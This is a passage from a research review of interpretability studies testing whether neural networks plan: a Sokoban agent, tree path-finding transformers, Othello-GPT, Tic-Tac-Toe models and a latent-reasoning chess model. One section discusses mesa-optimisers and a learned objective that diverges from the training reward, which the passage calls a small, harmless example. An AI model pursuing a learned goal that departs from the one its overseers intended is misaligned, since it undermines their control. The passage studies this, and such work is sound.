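Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after every tick to see how plans develop. In all three layers, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. This match can improve even if the network settles on a bad plan, because it compares the plan with what the agent eventually does. But the agent solves more levels after thinking, so at least some of the plans must get better.

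Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent tends to pace in loops when its plan is still poor, and that the plan improves faster while it does so. When the agent began to pace, the probe's F1 score for box directions averaged 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other levels. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 elsewhere.

Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on levels like the one described earlier, where filling the nearest target blocks the corridor to the last box, and varied the corridor's length. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to do the same with a corridor of 10 squares and three with a corridor of 14. The decoded plans suggest that longer corridors take more ticks because the planned path grows backwards from the far end during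 the thinking steps, and the agent stops planning to block the entrance once the path reaches it.

A quick reaction to the entrance can't easily explain this, because the entrance looks the same whatever the corridor's length. But a simpler process than planning could produce the delay. For example, a signal could spread from the last box through every open square, marking which squares the agent must keep clear.

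### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the decoded plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed the network's memory while the agent played. They took the vector that a probe had learned for a label and added it to the memory of a chosen square:

g′_(x,y) = g_(x,y) + w_k

Here g_(x,y) is one layer's list of 32 numbers for the square at (x, y), and w_k is the vector for label k, such as "up" or "never". Adding w_k raises the probe's score for that label. If the network reads its plan from the same directions in its memory, the addition should also change the agent's route.

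The researchers designed two kinds of level, each with a short and a long solution. In the first, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. The researchers made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

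At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route until the agent entered that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with random vectors of similar size. They used five trained and five random probes, and the table gives the average success rate and standard deviation across each set of five.

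| Layer | Agent's route, trained vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

A result like this is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, which nearly any damage can cause. Damage is much less likely to make an agent take one particular detour and still put all four boxes on their targets. The direction vector also marks only the first square of the long route, so the network has to compute the rest. When the researchers decoded the network's plan a few steps later, it contained the long route. Jenner and colleagues had no comparable result in chess.

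### Random vectors that also worked

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. A likely reason is that the levels offer only two routes, so any disturbance that makes the short route unattractive may send the agent down the long one, even if the vector has nothing to do with plans.

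The "never" vector might work in the same way, like an invisible wall. When Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and added only the direction vectors, the success rate fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Much of the 98.8% success rate for the agent's route therefore came from blocking the short route. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing despite its lower success rate, because random vectors almost never produced it and it depends less on the blocked squares.

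### Adding a later step to change an earlier one

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the agent responds to a plan's consequences. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a box and target at the entrance to a corridor. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of them, because it always blocked the corridor.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers added a direction vector to the entrance square, indicating that the agent would later walk through it. The vector didn't specify what to do with the box, so the network could benefit from it only by connecting the later walk with the present push and moving the box out of the way. Adding the vector in layer 2 often led the agent to solve the level, far more often than adding random vectors did. A vector that directly specified where to push the box did no better than chance in layer 2 but worked well in layer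 3. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 then updates the box's route.

The network might do this with a local rule, such as never leaving a box on a square that the agent still has to cross. Even this rule involves a small prediction about consequences, and it is useful only to a network that represents where the agent will go later. The experiment also avoids the main weakness of the two-route levels, because the agent has to finish a level that it otherwise fails.

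### Interventions on difficult levels

All of these levels are handmade, and most are much simpler than the ones the agent trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues criticised this and tested their own agent on the hard set. They also used a more careful intervention, which makes the smallest change to the memory that brings the chosen label's score up to a set value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

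Here h is the memory at a square and p is the probe's vector for the label. If the score h·p is already above α, nothing changes. The intervention also set the scores of the other labels to zero so that the square did not carry conflicting instructions. The paper reports that this method was needed to see effects on hard levels.

When the researchers changed the direction in which the agent planned to push a box, the agent followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed changes would have made the level harder or impossible to solve, for example by putting a box against a wall when it later had to be moved away. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. The agent's failure to follow many harmful changes is consistent with a network that evaluates the consequences of its moves. However, the researchers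 changed the plan on only one square at a time, so the agent may instead have followed the unchanged plan on the surrounding squares.

Changing a single step of the agent's own planned path in a crowded level worked in only 7.1% of cases, while keeping a whole path blocked in a simple level worked in 98.8%, so the two figures measure different things. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes and uses its plan for its own path when the box plan allows more than one route. In the handmade levels for the agent's route, the boxes are far away and both paths lead to them, so the agent's plan for its own path would have an unusually large influence. The evidence that plans control the agent in ordinary play therefore comes mostly from the experiments on box directions.

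### Plans and thinking time during training

If the agent uses these plans to benefit from extra thinking time, the plans and the benefit should appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. They retrained the probes on each copy and counted how many more medium levels the copy solved when given five thinking steps. Copies with more readable plans gained more from thinking. So did copies whose plans improved more over the 15 ticks, which is closer to what we would expect if the agent were planning.

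However, many abilities improve early in training, so two can improve together without one causing the other. A direct test would remove the plan from the memory during the thinking steps and check whether the gain disappears.

### Other networks and another game

DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, which may make this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet, a network with no memory between steps, on the same game. Its plans become more readable from layer to layer, up to about layer 10 for boxes and layer 16 for the agent's path. It seems to plan how to push the boxes before planning its own path. Interventions succeeded most often in the first layer, where the plans are harder to read, and the researchers had to multiply the vectors by 4.

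The evidence from Mini PacMan, where the agent collects food while ghosts chase it, is much weaker. The researchers found little sign of the approach directions they had successfully probed for in Sokoban. They could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they tried no interventions and chose the 16-step version after others had failed, so the result is only a starting point. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents that forage in a larger, more open world.

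### Revising a plan and comparing plans

Bush and colleagues support their second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, mainly with pictures of decoded plans. In some, the agent first plans to push a box through a corridor where it would get stuck, and a few ticks later the plan shows a longer route that works. In others, the plan first assigns two boxes to the same target, then moves one of them to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan only sometimes changed.

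These examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them to illustrate each kind of behaviour and do not report how often it occurs. A plan could also change from a bad route to a good one without the agent evaluating either. The first route could be a rough guess based on distance, which fades as information about the walls arrives.

Bush and colleagues conclude from the same pictures that the agent's method resembles a parallel, two-way search, in which several planned routes at a time grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet. Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious. They would expect a search to hold plans side by side and give each a separate value, but they found no sign of either. They have low confidence in this negative result, since the network might compare plans in a form their probes could not read. The two groups disagree less than their wording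 suggests, because a route can grow from both ends without the network comparing it with another complete route.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) partly repeated the study by giving a group of language models the research question and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the original paper, which Chung had co-written. On average, the models' reports recovered 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings. The models did better on the probing results than on the interventions, and they did not find the two-way planning. Because they generally struggled to build on their probes, their failure to find it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

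More pictures of plans are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because a fading route looks the same whether the network has evaluated it as bad or merely failed to maintain it. Examining the network's weights is more useful. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) traces how the weights extend a planned path from one square to the next.

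## How the Sokoban agent's weights build and prune a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights that write and erase the Sokoban agent's planned routes. Studying these weights can show why some routes fade. Their DRC network has the same design as the one Bush and colleagues studied, and they trained it for 2 billion steps.

### Channels that store directions

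Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for each square of the board. A channel is a map of the board that takes the same one of these numbers from every square, so the network has 96 channels.

In some path channels, strong activity on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it in that channel's direction. In others, it means that when the agent is there, it will step in that channel's direction. About half of the path channels represent a single direction, while the rest mix several.

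The researchers labelled the channels by inspection, then checked the labels with a regression that predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's future moves. For the channels that track boxes, the predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual activity, but only 0.21 without the future moves. For the channels that mark targets, future moves made little difference, as expected (0.77 with them and 0.71 without). For the unlabelled channels, adding future moves raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.40, so these probably carry some information about later moves too, and the boundary between path channels and the rest isn't sharp.

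Two boxes may need to leave the same square in different directions at different times. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for about 10 to 50 steps ahead. While the short-term "right" channel is active on a square, it blocks the short-term "down" channel there, and a long-term channel stores the later downward push. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the block ends and the long-term channel activates the short-term "down" channel. The plan therefore represents roughly when each push should happen, but not as the ordered list of actions that Bush and colleagues had looked for.

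### Erasing what the channels remember

To test whether the agent depends on the path channels, the researchers erased the information these channels had carried over from earlier steps. At each step, they replaced the old contents with whatever the network could compute from the current board alone, rather than setting the channels to zero.

Refreshing the channels disrupts the network less than zeroing them, because they still receive ordinary values and reflect where the boxes and walls are. This isolates the contribution of memory. With cruder methods, almost any channel might look essential. When the researchers replaced the network's whole hidden state, the memory that contains these channels, with its average values, the agent solved no levels.

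| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate | Approximate solve rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% (±2.8) | 32% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% (±1.9) | 69% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% (±2.4) | 45% |

The drops are almost certainly relative to the original solve rate, not percentage points, because the researchers describe solving no levels as a 100% drop even though the intact network solves only 76.6% of medium levels. The right-hand column applies the relative drops to that figure.

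The random selection of 37 is the important control, because erasing 59 channels would probably do more damage than erasing 37, whatever they held. With equal numbers, erasing path channels still does about four times as much damage. But the test would also pick out channels that held anything else that takes several steps to compute, such as a map of the squares the agent can reach. The evidence that these channels hold directions comes from the regression and from experiments that change their contents.

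### One plan on a small board

The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel computes a new value for a square from the values on that square and its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues simplify the result, a channel's activity h on one square, to

h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i·j)

Here μ is a constant, and i, j and o are gates, which are numbers that the kernels compute from the board and from activity in this and other channels. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The gates i and o can be negative, while j lies between 0 and 1. An obstacle can therefore make a channel's activity negative by pushing o below zero, and a competing direction can suppress the activity by pushing j towards zero.

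The made-up board below shows how these mechanisms work together. Walls surround it, and the agent can walk along row d to get behind the box.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | floor | floor | floor | wall | target |
| b | floor | floor | wall | wall | floor |
| c | floor | box | floor | floor | floor |
| d | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The agent can solve this level by pushing the box right along row c to c5 and then up to the target. If it pushes the box up first, which looks equally promising, the box gets stuck in row a, where a wall blocks the way to the target.

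The first kernels detect the box and the target and mark short route segments beside them. From the box at c2, the "right" channel becomes active along row c and the "up" channel along column 2. From the target at a5, the "up" channel becomes active on b5, because a box on b5 would have to move up to reach the target.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the segments. Most of their weight goes to continuing straight and less to turning, so a route tends to turn only where it can't go straight on. The route along row c grows from the box to c5, the route from the target grows backwards to the same square, and the two join. Bush and colleagues had inferred this two-way planning from pictures of decoded plans.

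Negative contributions at walls and targets keep a route from running through them. On the failing route, the box would go up to a2 and then right to a3, where it would meet the wall. The wall makes the activity there negative, and the kernels that normally extend a route backwards from a target carry this negative value back through a2 and b2 to the box. This weakens the "up" channel at c2.

At c2 the "right" and "up" channels also inhibit each other, so a small advantage grows until only one direction is left. The researchers call this winner-takes-all selection. Here "right" wins because its route has joined the one from the target and "up" has lost support from its dead end.

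The agent still has to turn the box's route into its own steps. Its channels copy the box's route one square back, where the agent must stand to push, and separate kernels extend a walking route from the agent to the box. Four channels select the step planned for the agent's current square, and another four spread that choice across the board, where the network's output stage can read it. After each step, the new positions of the agent and boxes cancel the completed part of the plan.

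### Breaking the pruning and the selection

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning on a 20-by-20 level. The planned route grew backwards from the target to a junction, continued straight on, turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative activity then spread back from the second wall and weakened the choice to go straight at the junction. The alternative turn became active, and by the ninth step the plan followed the correct route.

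When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network never dropped the bad route, and its plan ran through the wall. So in this level, the route normally fades because it hits an obstacle, not because the network fails to maintain it. This means the network evaluates the route in a limited way, based on where it leads.

To test how the network selects a plan, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one going right then down and the other down then right. At first, both routes were about equally active. Over the next two steps, the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network can hold two rival routes at once and uses these connections to select one. In their earlier study, they had found no sign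 of plans held side by side.

### Routes that fade on large boards

Some routes do fade only because the network fails to maintain them. On boards much larger than those it trained on, activity weakens as the plan gets longer. On a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, the plan reaches no further than 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier tested the network on simple zig-zag corridors. It solved them up to a size of 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however much computing time they gave it.

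The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 by 40. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4 instead, the plan on the 40-by-40 level entered a loop that the network could no longer back out of, and activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

Strengthening the weights worked, which supports the account of why the network fails more than the details of how it plans, because stronger weights are an obvious remedy for any signal that dies out with distance. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so other parts of the network probably help to sustain the plan.

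The network's output stage works only on 10-by-10 boards, so for these tests the researchers replaced its roughly 800,000 parameters with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next action from the last layer. The probe's action matched that of the original output stage 77.9% of the time, so some failures on large boards may come from the probe.

### Channels compared with probes

An experimenter who knows which channels hold the plan can change these path channels directly, instead of adding a probe's direction to the memory. They then check whether the box or the agent goes the new way.

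| Direction changed | Through path channels | Through probes, best case | Through probes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a box goes | 86.3% | 82.5% | 49.3% |
| Where the agent goes | 53.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, so the comparison is fair only if the channel scores follow the same rule. If the channel scores are plain averages, the comparison understates how well the channels did.

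For boxes, the best-case gap is small, so the probe probably found most of what the network uses. The probe for the agent's route predicted its future steps fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3%, but changing the memory along the probe's direction rarely changed those steps. The channel result suggests that much of this failure came from the probe, rather than from the network hardly using a plan for the agent's own path.

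One likely reason is that a probe learns to use any information that predicts the label. The agent's route depends heavily on the boxes' routes, so a probe can predict it partly from the box channels, and changing those channels does not directly change the agent's next step. The memory's layout may also contribute, because many channels store the plan one square away from the place it refers to, and one is off by two squares. A probe that reads and changes one square at a time may write the new direction in the wrong place.

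Nearly half of the attempts to change the agent's path failed, even when made through the channels. The network has several channels for each direction, and the box plan continues to influence the agent's steps.

### Part of a transition model

DRC has no built-in transition model (a model of what each action leads to), but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that its plan-extension kernels encode part of one. For example, a box that moves right from c2 arrives at c3, and the kernel for the "right" channel passes activity from c2 to c3.

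The network's design explains some of this, since any signal in its memory has to spread from square to square. But the network learned from playing to spread activity in a "right" channel to the right and to stop it at walls, which the design doesn't require.

The extension kernels encode only part of a model of Sokoban. They describe how one object moves from square to square. A complete model would also represent that the agent must be able to get behind a box before pushing it, and that moving one box can open or close a route for another. The kernels also don't compute a whole future board, as a search program would before evaluating a position.

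### The claim that the network is an internal optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A neural network that does this is a mesa-optimiser, because training, which is also an optimisation process, produced it. The definition depends on how a system works inside. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

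Hubinger and colleagues worried that the objective a network learns might differ from the one it was trained on. If every door in an agent's training mazes is red, the agent may learn to look for red things and ignore a blue door later. To study this problem, researchers need a network that really optimises something.

The researchers first called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser in 2024. *Pacing outside the box*, a post announcing the network's release, used the term because thinking time improved the network's play. A reader asked how they knew that the network used the extra time to search rather than to work out more complex features of the current board, as a deeper network would. They had little evidence to answer with at that stage.

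The path channels provide a much better answer, because in them the network holds rival routes, lowers the activity of those that run into obstacles and keeps the strongest. This process fits the definition of search in Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier study reasonably well, as long as fragments count as plans. It also explains why their earlier probe for the value of a plan found nothing. There is no separate score to find, because the activity that marks a route also indicates how good the route is, and this activity is spread over many squares.

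It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but describes what was found as "sort of a value function". The network marks the targets and builds routes to them wherever they are, but its preference for routes that reach a target is built into the same kernels that draw the routes. Nobody has identified a component that represents the goal and that an experimenter could change while leaving the planning intact. Finding one would make the case for an explicit objective much stronger.

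In one experiment, the researchers set up a level with a long route on the left and a short one on the right, and started the network's memory with both routes partly drawn. When each route needed two more squares to reach the target, the network completed both, kept the longer one and erased the shorter. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one two, it kept the short one. The network seems to keep whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shorter one because activity spreads one square at a time.

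The training reward included a penalty for every step, so a network that followed the reward exactly would have compared route lengths. The network's failure to do so is a small and harmless example of the mismatch Hubinger and colleagues described. It is weak evidence of a separate objective, because a signal spreading through a maze would show the same preference without representing any goal.

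The Sokoban research grew out of work on a network that solves mazes in a similar way. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post based on pictures of that network's output, describes how the network marks dead ends as negative and spreads the marks back to the last junction until only the correct path remains. The post calls the network technically a learned optimiser, but says its range of goals is too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable systems. The Sokoban network's task is harder because some pushes can't be undone and it has to choose between competing routes. Still, the only goal anyone has seen it pursue is getting boxes onto targets, and the evidence that it searches is stronger than the evidence that it has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

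### Other training runs and open questions

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same design four more times from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 single-direction channels in each network, compared with 38 labelled by hand in the original. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels agreed only moderately well with the hand labels (an F1 score of 73.7%), so the exact counts aren't reliable. All four new networks had long-term and short-term channels, and kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards. Most also had mutual inhibition between directions.

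The original network's method is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the comparison covers only the channels and their average weights, and the detailed tests of pruning and selection come from the original network. Averages can also hide irregularities. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels connecting the original network's "down" channels, most did not show the clean pattern that appears in the average.

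The inhibition between directions develops early. The researchers measured it at different points in training with

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

where s is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and c is the average weight to channels for other directions. A score of 1 means that each direction strengthens itself and weakens its rivals. The score rose from about −1 to 1 between roughly 10 and 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the way through, and the weights continued to grow after that.

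Several things remain unexplained. The agent sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but the researchers don't know what determines when it switches. A slight change to an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can change its route for no apparent reason. The researchers' simplified formula also leaves out part of each layer's memory, the cell state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step lowers the solve rate by about 21%, so it must matter in some levels.

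All five networks also have a board-shaped memory, which may make this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. A transformer that receives a maze or a game as a line of text has no such memory and may solve the same kind of problem quite differently.

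## Transformers trained on path-finding and board games as text

Unlike Leela and the Sokoban agent, a transformer that receives a puzzle or game as a sequence of tokens must infer from the sequence how the parts of the puzzle or board are connected before it can look ahead. Interventions on a model that finds paths through trees affect specific future steps. Interventions on the board-game models mostly affect the representation of the current position or the final choice of move, which is much weaker evidence of look-ahead.

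### Working back from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. Each node has at most two children, and every node except the root has one parent. The prompt lists the connections in the tree, then names the goal, which is at the end of a branch, and then the root. The model has to output the path from root to goal, one node at a time. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The training set covered only a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so memorisation can't explain this accuracy.

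Suppose the root A leads to B and C, C leads to D, and D leads to the goal G. The model should output C first, but the connections from A to B and C don't show which branch leads to G. The model can find the path without choosing between branches if it works backwards from G, because each node has only one parent, whereas it might have to try both branches if it worked forwards from A. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of similar problems, also treats finding the path backwards as a necessary first stage of finding it forwards.

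Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model works backwards, climbing one level of the tree per layer:

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each connection onto the token for its end, so the token for D also records that D comes from C. The head also copies the goal, G, to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer.
2. In layer 2, the head looks for the connection that ends at G and copies its start, D, to the last position.
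3. Layer 3 adds C in the same way, and layer 4 adds A.

The last position now holds the whole path, and the model can output C, the node just below A. With six layers, the model can climb at most five connections this way.

The main evidence comes from causal scrubbing, a kind of patching that should leave the answer unchanged if the researchers' account is right. According to that account, the only thing the layer 3 head contributes in the example is the node two steps above the goal. The researchers therefore replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that also had C two steps above the goal. They measured how much of the model's performance survived with

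(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, for the scrubbed model, for uniform guessing and for the intact model. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm. On paths of up to five steps, the scores were close to 1 for every head.

A head with no effect on the model's output would also score close to 1. But this model has only one head per layer, so all information about the tree must reach the last position through these six heads. The test can also fail, as it did on longer paths, where the same swaps in the last two layers made the model confidently wrong. Those heads must be doing something else on those paths.

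In this case the interventions do act on information about future steps. In the example, D is the second node the model will output, and the layer 2 head moves it to the last position before the model has output the first. A useful further test would be to insert a node from the other branch and check whether the model turns towards B, much as Bush and colleagues intervened to make their Sokoban agent take a longer route.

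This model also shows how look-ahead can be built from simple parts. Each head only completes a pattern, by finding a connection that ends at a given node and copying where it starts. By repeating this step, the model works out a path it has never seen. It follows a single line with no alternatives, so this isn't search.

### Paths longer than five steps

To solve longer paths, the model also works backwards from other nodes in the tree. It stores the results at tokens no longer needed for anything else, such as commas, which are called register tokens. If the last position holds the path from B through C to the goal, and a register token holds a path from A through E to B, the model can join the two at B.

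These tokens come before the goal in the prompt, and information flows only towards later tokens, so the model has to prepare the pieces without using the goal to select them.

A probe recovered the stored pieces after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 93%. The researchers then replaced the register tokens' activations at that layer with activations from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, almost no effect at five steps, and a large effect beyond that. This is good evidence that the model uses the stored pieces, because general damage would probably have harmed performance on short paths too.

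When the model can't complete a path, it also has a fallback that looks one step ahead. Its last two heads raise the scores of the current node's children, unless those children are dead ends. Probes could read the children from the last position almost perfectly after layer 6 (an F1 score of 98%), but not at all after layer 4. The fallback often helps on long paths, which tend to have fewer branches in these trees, so a correct answer on a long path is weak evidence that the model computed the whole path.

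Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards, although they trained the model on shuffled lists. They also gave each node one token for when it starts a connection and another for when it ends one, which makes the lookup easier than in ordinary text.

Not all transformers are limited to climbing one level per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which each extra layer doubles how far ahead a model can check before each move. A construction alone does not show whether ordinary training would find such a method. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small transformers trained from scratch solved most path problems that needed three steps of planning, but their advantage over guessing soon disappeared with more steps or more branches. The successful models seemed to work backwards, though this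 evidence comes from their attention patterns, not from interventions.

### Tracking a board is not looking ahead

Othello-GPT, the best-known transformer trained on a board game as text, was an important early case of editing what a model represents. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the model, which receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves could legally come next. Its training included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but a probe could recover the state of the board from its activations.

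Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. They changed a disc's owner in the model's internal board by adding the matching direction to the model's activations at every layer, then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. This shows that the model uses its internal board to choose legal moves.

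However, whether a move is legal depends only on where the discs are now, so Othello-GPT could get every prediction right without representing what happens after the move. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes the training data as 20 million games of random legal moves, so training also gave the model no reason to look ahead. A look-ahead test needs a model that prefers some legal moves to others because of their results, but Othello-GPT learned to treat all legal moves as equally likely.

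The tree model tracks and looks ahead in different layers. Its first layer records how the nodes are connected, which is like representing a board. Look-ahead begins in layer 2, where the model starts to follow those connections from the goal.

Several newer studies mainly tested the first of these abilities. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that TaxiGPT, a model trained on random routes through Manhattan, contains an accurate street map. Interventions showed that its representation of the current intersection favours turns that are legal there, which again concerns the present position. The paper concludes that the map alone does not explain how the model navigates. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) probed language models trained to stack blocks and found that their activations encode which actions are valid, though a valid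 action can still lead away from the goal.

A model may also compute something at one token because it will help at later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training did not reward such preparation. The myopic model represented the board much more weakly, but it also never learned to predict moves as well, so the lack of preparation may not be the only reason for the weaker representation. Even if it is, a model can store the current board for later use without predicting any later move.

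### Swapping paired boards in Tic-Tac-Toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train general language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe. The reward depended partly on choosing the best move, determined by searching every possible continuation. After training, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose the best move in about 76% of positions, up from 8%. The best move depends on later moves, so these models are better suited than Othello-GPT to tests for look-ahead. But the game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a model could learn many of the best moves as patterns.

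The researchers built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the location of one of the opponent's pieces. Each board had a single best move, which was different for the two boards in a pair. They ran the model on one board and replaced its activations at the answer position in one layer with those from its run on the other board.

| Intervention | How often the model's move followed the other board |
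|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 |
| Paired board, layer 25 of 28 | 66 of 100 |
| Paired board, layer 13, 17 or 21 | No change from the unpatched model |
| Unrelated board instead of the paired one | 12 of 100 |

The 66 switches show that the activations at layer 25 largely determine the move, but not how the model arrived at it. The swap replaces at once everything encoded at the answer position, which could include the current board, the chosen move and any later moves the model has worked out. A model that had memorised the best move for each board would give the same result.

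The three earlier layers may still contribute to the choice of move, even though the swaps there had no effect. After those swaps, the later layers could still get information about the original board from the rest of the prompt. The model may also have computed its move at other token positions and copied it to the answer position only in the later layers.

The control with unrelated boards is harder to interpret. According to an appendix, the 12 cases are ones where the model played the unrelated board's move. If the activations at layer 25 contained a finished choice, an unrelated board's choice should have carried over about as often as a paired board's. It may have carried over less often because the last three layers still check the move against the original board, where it may be illegal or belong to the wrong player.

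Nagar and Tan also probed for the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block or can force a win. These probes scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was scored perfectly throughout. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to make more use of information already explicit in the prompt. The flat score is evidence against a growing grasp of strategy, at least in a form these probes could detect. But the probes were applied only at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote out its reasoning, and none tested for a specific later move.

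The written reasoning sometimes contains a plan. In one example, the model, playing O, explains that taking a certain square will force X to block and so win the game. This is very weak evidence of planning, because X already occupies the square where it is supposed to block. Nagar and Tan count the move as optimal, but X wins whichever of the two empty squares O takes, so either move would have counted as optimal.

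A more direct test could use forks, moves that create two winning threats at once. Researchers would look for activations that represent the winning squares, then remove only those activations. If the model chooses the fork because of the wins that follow, its preference for the fork should fall while its other moves stay sensible.

### Replacing a chess model's unwritten thoughts

A language model normally turns its final activations into a token, which becomes its next input. Some models instead use latent reasoning, in which the activations themselves become the next input and no token is produced. Each of these steps is called a thought. Thoughts seem a natural place to store a plan, and *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested whether a chess model uses them that way.

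The model, based on Qwen3-14B, receives a position as text and runs through four such thoughts. It then writes about captures, threats and possible improvements before giving a move. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Kshirsagar replaced the four thoughts in five ways, before and after this training, and later repeated the tests on the trained model with 1,000 positions.

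| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before training | Legal moves after training | After training, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One average thought for every board | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of matching size | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing (the positions are removed) | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| A padding token | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
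| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

The first row after training shows 58% instead of 61% because Kshirsagar reran the model for these tests, and its results vary slightly between runs.

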